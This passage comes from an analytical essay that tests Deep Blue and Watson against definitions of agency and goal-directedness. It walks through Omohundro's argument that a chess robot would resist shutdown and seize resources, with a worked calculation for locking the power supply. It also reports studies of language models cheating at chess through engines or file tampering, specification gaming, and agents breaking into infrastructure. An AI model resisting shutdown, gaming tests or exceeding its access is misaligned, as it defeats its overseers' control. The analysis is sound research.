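and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has enough trials to find out. Choosing right now succeeds only 30 percent of the time. If the mouse switches to the left, it counts as an agent. If it goes on choosing right, it was only following a habit that used to work.

Deep Blue responded to every change on the board, but a player can do that while following one fixed policy, a rule for what to do in each position. The test is whether the policy itself would change. In the earlier example of minimax search, move C guaranteed 45 points, while move B led to 400 points if the opponent chose the worse reply. A player who learned that the opponent always chose the worse reply would switch to B. Deep Blue would continue to play C, because its search assumed the best reply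 from every opponent.

Deep Blue could not have adapted to new rules of chess by itself either, because its chips generated moves with fixed circuits. Shah's program for noughts and crosses passes this test because it reads the rules before choosing a move. Whether a minimax program is an agent by this definition therefore depends on whether it can take the rules as input.

The verdict changes if Deep Blue's team is included, because the engineers altered the evaluation function between games and the team chose openings to suit the match situation. Kenton and colleagues make a similar argument about a thermostat. If someone rebuilt the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.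 A reader of Shah's post similarly suggested that goal-directed behaviour went into making the giant lookup table. Shah agreed that the table had been selected according to some goal, but answered that the goal need not be inside the machine.

Watson passes part of the test without its team's help. Its chance of answering a Daily Double correctly plays the same role in its bets as the ice does for the mouse. If a category made its answers less reliable, its results on the earlier clues would lead it to bet less.

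Watson was less flexible about its opponents. For Final Jeopardy, it calculated the best reply to the bets people had typically made in past games. Tesauro and colleagues recognised that someone who watched it often enough might learn to exploit this, and they relied partly on each contestant seeing only a few games. If the rules had changed so that wrong answers carried no penalty, the engineers would have had to rebuild the simulator and retrain the networks, as they did when they adapted Watson to a two-game match.

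### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. By their definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict it well by supposing that it optimises that function. They call the number *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. With slightly simplified notation, it is

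MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

In the formula, d is the choice the system makes, s is the information it has, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over what it actually does. Each q is a prediction of its behaviour, and the formula uses whichever q predicts best. Subtracting log(1/n) compares that prediction with a random guess among the n options.

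The predictions q come from the utility function. For every average utility that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and a level of skill. For a single choice, this gives

q(d) = e^(βu(d)) / Σ e^(βu(d′))

where u is the expected utility of an option, the sum covers all the options, and β represents skill. If β is 0, the prediction is a random choice. The larger β is, the more the prediction concentrates on the best option.

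In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse can see where the cheese is and runs towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction also gives running towards it a probability of 80 percent. The average of log q is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess between two options scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that runs at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour equally well. The researchers suggest adding a minus sign in this case if the result seems odd.

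We can apply the measure to Watson's cautious Daily Double bet in one of the practice games if we assume that only three bets were possible. The engineers estimated the chances of winning with the two larger bets, but the chance for the $5 bet is invented for this example.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Best prediction, if the goal is to win |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 70.0% | 1.6% |
| $6,700 (Watson's choice) | 76.4% | 46.6% |
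| $9,300 | 76.6% | 51.8% |

With winning as the objective, Watson's choice scores log 0.466 − log(1/3) = 0.34. A bet of $9,300 would have scored log 3 = 1.10, the maximum for three options. If the objective also includes the team's penalty for risk, which made $6,700 the best bet, Watson's choice scores 1.10 too. The low figure doesn't mean that Watson cared little about winning, because the two larger bets were almost equally good for winning, and so that aim is little help in predicting which one it would choose.

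Deep Blue always played C, so its choice among moves A, B and C gives the same maximum of 1.10 if the utility function is the search score. Measured against winning, the figure would depend on how often each move actually wins. Calculating this figure requires trying different policies in the environment. MacDermott and colleagues, whose own experiments used a grid of 40 squares, warn that the calculation may be intractable in large problems.

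In one of those experiments, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well. By the same reasoning, beating Kasparov is much better evidence than beating a beginner that a machine's moves are directed at winning, because many poor policies would also beat a beginner.

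The measure has difficulty distinguishing the goal of winning from the goal of reaching good positions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. In chess, the first 40 moves affect the result almost entirely through the position they produce. A player whose early moves are strongly directed at winning will therefore also appear to be directed at certain positions. An observer cannot tell from the moves alone which of the two the player pursued for its own sake, so answering that question for Deep Blue requires examining the program itself.

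The measure avoids the trivial utility function only if the user chooses the variables sensibly. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score when its own actions are treated as its goal, so the user has to choose a different goal, such as the result of the game. MacDermott and colleagues also concede that MEG depends on the situations in which they observe the system, a point on which the test in *Discovering Agents* does better. They object that this test can give different answers for the same causal model, depending on which variables someone has labelled as rules that can change.

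### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure such as MEG describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Their best argument is that the same behaviour often fits several goals, some described more finely than others. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Deep Blue's exchanges when its king was in danger fitted both "protect the king" and "take pieces off the board".

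The question can have an answer, however, when a machine has an explicit objective. Watson's betting code assigned a value to each finishing place and none to the margin of victory itself. Those values were in the machine whether or not an observer chose to model Watson as having them.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the program did no better than chance. They conclude that a goal can take so many internal forms that it leaves no recognisable trace, though they allow that their program may have been the wrong kind. The experiment is weak evidence about goals in general, because each network only learned to sort points into two groups. Goals are easier to look for in Watson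 and Deep Blue, because their engineers wrote down what the numbers inside them meant.

Another of their objections is that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse could find cheese by learning to look for something yellow. Similarly, Deep Blue searched for high scores, and it played chess well because people had arranged for high scores to go with winning positions. Whether its goal was the win or the score therefore depends partly on that arrangement.

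The example with two mice applies directly to games. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, an observer has to model each mouse's model of the other, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Both IBM machines avoided this regress. Deep Blue's search treated Kasparov as if he judged positions by the machine's own evaluation function, and Watson used statistics about past players. These shortcuts made the machines weaker in some respects, but make it easier to say what each was maximising.

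*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, is more optimistic. It proposes testing a system by intervening on it, to separate the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". For Watson, someone could cut the credit for second place from a half to an eighth and see whether it bets more boldly, as it would in the earlier example with a bold and a cautious bet. For Deep Blue, someone could raise the value of a draw and see whether it took draws that it had refused before. Both machines stored information that passes a test of this kind.

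It is less clear whether they stabilised it. If someone had altered an entry in one of Deep Blue's tables during a game, the program that reset the values would probably have overwritten the change before the next search. That is a limited form of stabilisation, since a change to the program itself would have stayed.

### The verdicts

| Test | Deep Blue | Watson |
|---|---|---|
| One objective throughout | No. The values changed between searches, and stored moves had no score | No. It chose answers by correctness and bets by its chance of winning |
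| Fits some utility function | Yes, as everything does | Yes, as everything does |
| Optimiser (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes when searching, no when playing stored moves | Yes for bets, debatable for answers |
| Consequentialist (Arbital) | Yes when searching, within chess | Yes for bets, no for answers |
| Agent (Kenton and colleagues) | Not by itself, but yes together with its team | Partly by itself, and yes together with its team |
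| Goal-directed (MacDermott and colleagues) | Highly, towards its search score. Towards winning, uncalculated | Highly, towards its risk-adjusted objective. Less so towards winning alone |

The sharpest disagreement is over Deep Blue, which is clearly an optimiser but a poor example of an agent. Hubinger and colleagues look at how a system chooses its moves, and Deep Blue chose them by searching for a high score. Kenton and colleagues look at what the system would do if its moves had different effects. Deep Blue searched very well, but its assumptions about the rules and the opponent were built in, and it could not revise them.

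The verdicts on Watson differ mostly because the definitions apply to different parts of it. The answering component found facts, and the strategy component used them. A definition based on consequences therefore applies only to the strategy component, while one based on searching for a high score may apply to both.

The last two rows also depend on choices that the definitions leave open. Applying the test in *Discovering Agents* requires deciding whether the engineers belong to the system, and calculating MEG requires choosing a utility function. A contestant facing Watson's next bet can ignore the engineers and use the objective in the betting code. The engineers matter most to someone planning to change the rules of the show, because they would have to rebuild the machine.

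## Why did neither machine seek resources or resist being switched off?

Neither machine could predict its own shutdown or choose an action that would prevent one. Deep Blue compared chess moves by the positions they led to, and Watson's strategy component compared bets by their effect on the quiz. Both were maximisers for at least part of their work. A well-known argument, illustrated with a chess-playing robot, predicts that a capable enough maximiser will protect itself and gather resources.

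### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. When he presented the argument at a conference in March 2008, he warned that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). He called these tendencies *drives*, meaning that systems will have them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

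He gave a fuller version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), where the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The argument needs five premises:

1. The robot chooses the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Its goal covers games that it has not yet played.
3. It can predict that it will win none of those games if somebody unplugs it.
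4. It has some action that makes unplugging less likely, and can recognise it as such.
5. Nothing in its goal counts against that action.

Omohundro argues that because the robot's utility function gives no negative weight to murder, the robot has a reason to kill the roboticist if he keeps trying to unplug it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will unplug it before it plays any of them. It could remove that risk by locking the door to the power supply, which would take as long as winning five games. It can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins if it ignores the risk and 995 if it locks the door, so it locks the door even if it has no fear of death.

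The same reasoning applies to resources. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro remarked in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the switch-off argument, while very smart people kept disputing it.

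In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) made the argument more precise by tying self-preservation to a final goal that "extends some way into the future". A robot whose only goal concerned its next move would have little reason to keep itself running until next week. Bostrom also distinguished having an instrumental reason from recognising it, and expected more intelligent agents to recognise more of their reasons. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, since most people have a good reason to fill in their tax returns but nobody would say they have a drive to.

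### Deep Blue and the plug

Deep Blue met the first premise whenever it was searching. Its evaluation function contained nothing about people, so it also met the last premise, and its safety did not come from good values.

The second premise is doubtful because Deep Blue's search covered only the current game, although the team adjusted the value of a draw to suit the match. The third and fourth premises are false because Deep Blue's options were legal chess moves and its predictions were chess positions. It did track one resource that was not on the board, the time left on its clock, but it could use that time only by rules the engineers had written. It had no representation of its processors, its power supply or the people operating it.

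If somebody had unplugged Deep Blue during game 6 and left it off, its clock would have run out and it would have lost. In Bostrom's terms, there was an instrumental reason for Deep Blue to stay on, but it could not recognise that reason. A Deep Blue a thousand times faster could not have recognised it either, because it would only have examined more chess positions.

Simply adding the plug to its model would not have been enough either. Suppose the engineers had included a probability p that somebody would pull the plug before the end of the game, and a value L for the resulting loss:

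value of a move = (1 − p) × V + p × L

Here V is the move's value if the game continues. In the earlier minimax example, moves A, B and C were worth 30, 10 and 45. If p is 0.1 and L is −1,000, their values fall to −73, −91 and −59.5, and C is still best. The risk is the same whichever move Deep Blue plays, so it changes all the values but not their order. Only an option that changed p could have affected the order. A chess move might have changed p indirectly, for instance if a terrible game had led IBM to cancel the project, but Deep Blue had no way to work that out.

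Omohundro's other predictions fail for the same reason. He expects a system to defend its utility function, which he calls its most precious part. But whenever Deep Blue's engineers or its own software changed the evaluation function, the search maximised the new score. Omohundro also warns that a robot built to maximise a stored count of its wins might raise the count without playing. Deep Blue searched for high scores, but no chess move could alter the tables that produced them.

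### Watson's bets

Watson's strategy component looked further ahead than Deep Blue did. In the televised match, its bets in the first game took account of how the second might go, so its goal extended some way into the future. But it could only choose how much to bet, which clue to pick and whether to buzz. It predicted only scores and finishing places, and its simulated training games never included a player losing power.

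Within the game, Watson did pursue resources. It sought dollars only because they raised its chance of winning, which is the kind of instrumental goal that Omohundro describes. The goal lasted only as long as the money was useful. With one clue left, for example, Watson's best choice was sometimes not to buzz.

| Premise | Deep Blue | Watson's strategy component |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses what it expects to serve its goal best | Yes, when searching | Mostly |
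| Its goal reaches into the future | Only within the current game | To the end of the match |
| It can predict the effect of a shutdown | No | No |
| It can recognise an action that would prevent one | No | No |
| Nothing in its goal counts against that action | True | True |

The argument therefore fails for Deep Blue and Watson because it depends on a machine connecting its own actions with its own shutdown. To do that, a machine needs a prediction in which it stops running and an option that it expects to make this less likely, and these two machines had neither.

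Neither machine would have sought resources or resisted being switched off even if both had been perfect maximisers. An ideal Deep Blue would search every line of play to the end of the game, use no stored moves, and perfectly maximise a single, consistent utility function over wins, draws and losses. Its options would still be chess moves and its outcomes would still be finished games, so it would do nothing to stop someone unplugging it.

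A chess computer treats its computing power as fixed, which the word "maximiser" can obscure. Lukas Gloor, whose essay on AI risk Magnus Vinding answers in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, uses the chess computer as an example of a maximiser because it looks for the best move it can find with the time and computing power it has. He predicts that powerful maximisers would take over more and more computing power, up to that of a whole galaxy, to be slightly more certain of achieving their goals. That prediction applies only to systems that count computing power among the things they can change.

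None of this refutes Omohundro, who assumed in his talk that a system can at least partly model the future effects of its actions. He also limited his claim to "sufficiently advanced" systems, though he said they could be of any design. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without being advanced in the sense that matters for his argument.

### Was it the narrow domain?

Yudkowsky argues that a chess program of this kind is a consequentialist only within chess. The Arbital entry traces worrying strategies, such as resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers, to "some degree of consequentialism" combined with some grasp of the relevant domains. Deep Blue had the consequentialism but no grasp of anything except chess. On this view, Deep Blue was safe because its domain was limited, and the same kind of search could be dangerous in a wider domain.

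*The fantasies around basic AI drives*, a 2018 post on a Utrecht University website, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which people defined it, so it "makes no sense" to think that more computing power would lead the program to step outside that space. This is right about Deep Blue, but it does not cover a program whose designers have given it a wider search space, a case the post later raises.

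Watson supports the narrow-domain explanation in one respect. If narrow domains limited these machines, they should still have pursued instrumental goals within those domains, and Watson did pursue dollars in Jeopardy! as a means of winning the game.

But Watson also shows that "domain" needs a more careful definition, because its knowledge was much broader than its planning. Its library of encyclopedias and news reports presumably included articles about electricity and about IBM. If a clue had asked what a computer needs in order to run, Watson might well have answered correctly. The strategy component, which planned only for the quiz, could not use that knowledge. It received only estimates of how likely Watson was to be right, and a confidence of 0.9 is the same input whether the answer is "electricity" or "Argentina".

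Watson's answering component resembled what AI researchers call an *oracle*, a system meant to answer questions instead of acting to reach goals. Arbital's entry notes that many proposals for using oracles involve asking them for plans, which reintroduces consequentialism. Watson's engineers did something milder by passing the answering component's confidence to a planner that could only play *Jeopardy!*.

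### Vinding's objection

Vinding replies to Omohundro that a chess robot would need "an enormous host of intellectual tools and faculties" just to realise that money or self-protection might help its chess. Those faculties are very hard to build, and he thinks making them all serve one supreme goal is harder still, perhaps impossible. Some might have their own subgoals, such as preserving the larger system, which could eventually override the goal of playing chess. He compares this to people, whose competing drives prevail at different times.

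The two machines offer some support for both parts of this objection. The Watson team spent about four years building a system for a single quiz show, and it still could not plan anything outside the game. Its parts also did not fully serve one goal, because the answering component was built to find correct answers even when a wrong one would have helped Watson win. Deep Blue had a smaller version of this problem whenever a badly set value, such as the reward for an open file, made it play worse moves.

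Neither team was trying to build a machine that could act in the wider world. Watson's engineers kept its two components separate because that worked well enough, so the separation is only weak evidence that joining them more closely would have been hard. Neither machine had a subgoal that might have come to control its behavior.

Vinding's explanation also fits with Yudkowsky's, since the domain was narrow partly because a wider one would have required faculties nobody knew how to build. If a system had those faculties, Yudkowsky would expect planning across domains to lead to the dangerous strategies, whereas Vinding doubts that so many abilities would all serve a single goal.

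### Chess with access to the computer

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested systems with many of these faculties. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that the researchers told several language models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and let them enter moves through a computer's command line. Some models used Stockfish to find their moves or tampered with the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did this without any suggestion from the researchers, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only when prompted. The researchers found that o1-preview tried to cheat in a little over a third of its games, and R1 in about a tenth.

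Time (2025) contrasted these models with Deep Blue, which had won "by playing by the rules", but Deep Blue had no choice about following them. The language models could act on the computer that ran the game, and they had enough knowledge of computers to predict what their commands would do. Deep Blue could not act on its power supply, and it had no knowledge from which to predict the effect of being unplugged.

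Critics objected that the instructions were ambiguous. The researchers had told the models to win against an opponent they could hardly beat fairly, and had given them access to the files. Using the files could reasonably be interpreted as part of the task.

A later experiment shows that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a chess test by Goodhart Labs in which the model had access to a chess engine. The original instructions said that the test measured the model's ability to beat the best chess programs. *CheatBench* changed that one sentence to refer to the model's chess ability "with other players". The share of games in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the engine fell from 90 percent to 15 percent, and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 it fell from 30 percent to none. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but Astra's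 drop was still large, from 18 games to 3.

This is some support for Vinding. Omohundro's robot has one fixed goal, and a change of wording would not make it give up a useful tool, but the models seem to have been guided partly by predictions of what the user would accept.

Ambiguous wording doesn't fully explain the behaviour, though. In their own chess and Go tests, Phan and colleagues made it clear that they were testing the models' own play. They started the models in favourable positions against another model, so an honest win looked possible. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to use the engine, while GPT-6 Astra tried in 25 percent of games and Grok 4.7 tried in every game.

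Using a stronger engine is a small example of the search for computing power that Omohundro predicted. Phan and colleagues also cite a more serious incident outside chess, in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards during an evaluation, broke into research infrastructure and then into another company's systems. OpenAI said the pursuit of reward by unintended means contributed to the incident. The chess tests did not examine self-protection, because the models did not have to prevent a shutdown to play their games.

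Training also seems to affect how often models look for such shortcuts. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regarded the Palisade test as a single toy setting and built eight others. In one, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning, and the trained models exploited such loopholes 32 to 170 percent more often. This fits the Palisade results, in which both models that cheated unprompted had received this kind of training.

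Greater ability may also play a part, as Bostrom's point about recognising instrumental reasons would suggest. On four tasks other than chess, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat than three newer models did, and used fewer of those they detected.

Omohundro acknowledged that designers could explicitly counteract a drive. Phan and colleagues tried this by adding "Don't cheat!" to the chess instructions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 then cheated in none of their games, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87 percent of its games.

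## Do these machines show how later AI systems are built?

Only in part. Engineers still assemble AI systems from parts, but training now produces much of what Deep Blue's team set by hand and Watson's team divided among dozens of components. This affects an argument from the way AI has developed:

1. Engineers have built capable systems by assembling parts made for particular tasks.
2. A system assembled this way has no overriding goal.
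3. Engineers will build later, more capable systems in the same way.

If all three premises are true, later systems will not be the single-minded maximisers that many writers on AI risk describe. Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and Magnus Vinding have each defended some of the premises, though none makes the argument in quite this form.

### Hanson, Drexler and Vinding

In 2011, a few months after Watson's match, the economist Hanson debated Yudkowsky on whether one small AI project could overtake the rest of the world within weeks. In the transcript, printed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky guesses that researchers need about ten more deep insights into intelligence. Hanson compares a mind to New York, which he says is a great city because of thousands of small things rather than its layout. He predicts that few people would move to a better-planned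 city built in the desert.

Hanson summarized his case in a blog post, *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011). He wrote that research finds most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that older AI researchers tend to see each new design as a rearrangement of earlier ones. He credited most of the recent big successes to a "better ability to integrate a diversity of small contributions" and gave Watson as his first example. Watson fits that description well, since its 50 evidence scorers added an average of only 0.4 percentage points each.

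These reasons support the first premise and, if the pattern continues, the third. They have little bearing on goals, because the debate was about how fast AI would advance and who would control it. Hanson came closest to the subject when an audience member asked whether a computer might talk other computers into a revolution. He answered that most software is "socially compliant". A chimpanzee may do a task well for hours and then smash everything a week later, he said, and nobody would buy software that behaved like that. But this argument is about what customers will buy, so it would apply equally to software made in one piece.

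Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car than a city, because a car is a machine with a function. The comparison also counts against the second premise. A car has thousands of parts from many suppliers. None of them is for driving to the station, but together they get the driver there.

Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford, writes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that earlier studies of superintelligence usually treated AI as a mind inside a rational agent with a utility function, an idea first developed as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He instead describes AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. In his view, a collection of such services could eventually automate nearly all human work without any single agent in charge.

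Drexler accepts that people can build agents, which he calls "a class of service-providing products" in a line quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*. But he claims that progress in AI does not require them. This claim is weaker than the second premise and easier to defend, but it leaves open how many customers will want an agent anyway.

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding observes that people are not generally tempted to regard even the most advanced software, such as Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero, as a mind. He suggests that expecting future software to resemble a mind may be the same kind of mistake as expecting other people to think as we do. He writes that machines will become more competent, but that their competences may not serve "one goal to rule them all".

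Watson and AlphaZero are an odd pair, however, because their developers built them in nearly opposite ways.

### Chess after Deep Blue

DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced AlphaZero in December 2017. Its engineers supplied the rules of chess but no opening book, grandmaster games or hand-set values for rooks and pawns. AlphaZero played against itself, and a neural network learned from those games which moves to examine first and how good each position was. For the second task, training reduced the error

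(z − v)²

where v is the network's score for a position and z is the result of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose similar positions come up in 100 training games, and the side to move wins 50, draws 30 and loses 20. The score with the smallest average error is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.3. AlphaZero's scores therefore estimated the result of the game, which Deep Blue's did not.

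AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in less than 24 hours of training. According to Vinding, it played a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, and won 25 games as White and 3 as Black and drew 72. That score of 64 points out of 100 is equivalent to a lead of about 100 rating points. Tord Romstad, who helped write Stockfish, objected that DeepMind had used a year-old version on unsuitable hardware. Still, AlphaZero won while examining about 80,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's average. It also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by the same method.

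Vinding points out that this was not a leap from nothing in a single day, since AlphaZero depended on decades of work on hardware and years of work on algorithms. That is true, and it supports Hanson's account of where progress comes from. But a long history with many contributors did not give AlphaZero many objectives. Its engineers chose one, the result of the game, and training fitted the whole network to it. (A second part of the training taught the network to anticipate which moves the search would favour, and the search was looking for good results too.)

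Stockfish combined the two approaches from 2020 to 2024. Its volunteer developers had previously written its evaluation function by hand, as Deep Blue's team had. Version 12, released in September 2020, used a small neural network for most positions. The project reported that it would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost, with the programs playing the same opening once with each colour in each pair. The first network learned from scores that Stockfish had calculated by searching ahead with its old evaluation function, so its training data still depended on the hand-set values. Version 16.1 removed the hand-written function in February 2024.

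Stockfish is still an assembled machine. Programmers write its search, including many special rules about which lines to follow, and the network only scores positions. But the volunteers normally accept a change only after thousands of test games show that it helps, or at least does no harm. These games serve the same purpose as the weekly run did for Watson, and they measure wins, draws and losses directly.

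Training can also produce abilities that nobody designed. Deep Blue looked ahead because its engineers had written a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with the search switched off. They gave it puzzles in which the right first move depends on a later one. Disturbing the network's internal activity at the square where that later move would land made its choice of first move much worse than disturbing most other squares did. They also trained a simple program to predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity, and it was right 92 percent of the time in positions with one clear best line.

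So the network was using information about future moves to choose the present one. The experiment did not show it comparing many lines by an explicit score, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser. Unlike Deep Blue's engineers, who could say exactly where in the machine the planning happened, Leela's developers had to wait for somebody to find out.

### Question answering after Watson

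IBM tried to sell Watson's technology to hospitals and other businesses. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent about $62 million on a Watson system to advise on cancer treatment, then shelved the project. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health-data business to an investment firm, and a year later it reused the Watson name for watsonx, a set of tools for building products with language models.

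Language models had by then replaced systems like Watson. A language model is a single neural network that learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of a text. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 71 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, without looking anything up. Watson had scored 71.1 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues. The questions were different, so the match means little, but GPT-3 had no type scorers, place scorers or list of relations between cities and countries, and OpenAI had not built it for quizzes.

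Language models support each side of the 2011 debate only in part. Hanson had said that most successes come when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods "more vigorously", and that what a machine knows matters more than its design. Language models fit both remarks. But he had also praised Cyc, whose staff entered knowledge by hand, whereas language models got their knowledge from training. One general design now does what Watson needed many scorers to do, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But it takes far more data and computing power than his talk of a few insights suggested.

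The evidence for the third premise is weak. In both chess and question answering, developers replaced many hand-made parts with a trained network and got better results.

### Where the objective went

Anyone with Watson's code could have read that second place in the televised match was worth half as much as first, but a language model has no comparable line of code that sets out its goals. Developers train the model first to predict text and then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, to produce answers and actions that people or automatic tests reward. This training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network. The model still works after developers switch off the reward calculation, so whatever it pursues must depend on those numbers and on its instructions.

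The result of training may differ from what the developers rewarded, just as Deep Thought's tuning made it agree with grandmasters more often without making it play much better. Researchers have to test a model to find out what it pursues. They have recently tested whether models use their abilities fully, have consistent preferences, and err consistently in the same direction.

### Do models try as hard as they can?

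Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a lack of ability from a lack of effort. A model may build a poor tower because it can't measure blocks, or because it doesn't bother to. Measures based on success alone, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, do not distinguish the two. Their own measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

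A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allowed, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model could reach 18 cm by using its abilities fully but actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

The researchers estimated how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities by testing it on each step separately and combining the results in 10,000 simulations. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had an error of about 10 percent, so a good estimate took several readings. In other tasks, it had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

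Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Each took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

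The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including a separate test in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the measure captures something stable about a model. But the tests used models from 2024 and early 2025 on tasks with blocks, and the researchers left out models trained for long reasoning because those often made up the results of their own actions. The tests also covered only goals stated in the instructions. A model that stops measuring blocks early may be pursuing something else that training rewarded, such as keeping its answers short.

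Deep Blue would do well on this measure in one respect, since it never searched less carefully just because a move was one step in a long game.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are small programs that try to read information about the goal from a model's internal activity before and after it reasons. The agent performed well when the researchers transformed its surroundings without making the task harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task could distract it. Watson's betting code couldn't be distracted in this way because it received only the numbers it needed.

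### Are their preferences consistent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a utility function can describe language models' stated preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, with each pair in both orders, and asked which outcome the model would prefer.

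Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the gap between the two into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 percent of the time. If one set of such numbers predicts all of a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

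Larger models fitted the formula better. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of triples.

This is evidence that a model trained on a jumble of human writing can still have consistent preferences. Nobody wrote these rankings into the models, and some were unwelcome, such as those in which a model valued itself above human beings. On this narrow test, a large language model is more consistent than Deep Blue, whose ranking of two positions could change between searches.

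But the study mostly measured answers to questions. A model could rank 500 outcomes perfectly and do nothing to bring any of them about, much as Watson's answering component ranked candidate answers but had no preference about who won. For the maximiser model to hold, the ranking must also guide action.

### Do their mistakes point in one direction?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied action and reasoning through their failures. A machine that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep missing the target in the same direction, while a muddled one should miss in all directions. Statisticians already have a way to separate the two:

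error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers vary. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors cancel out on average.

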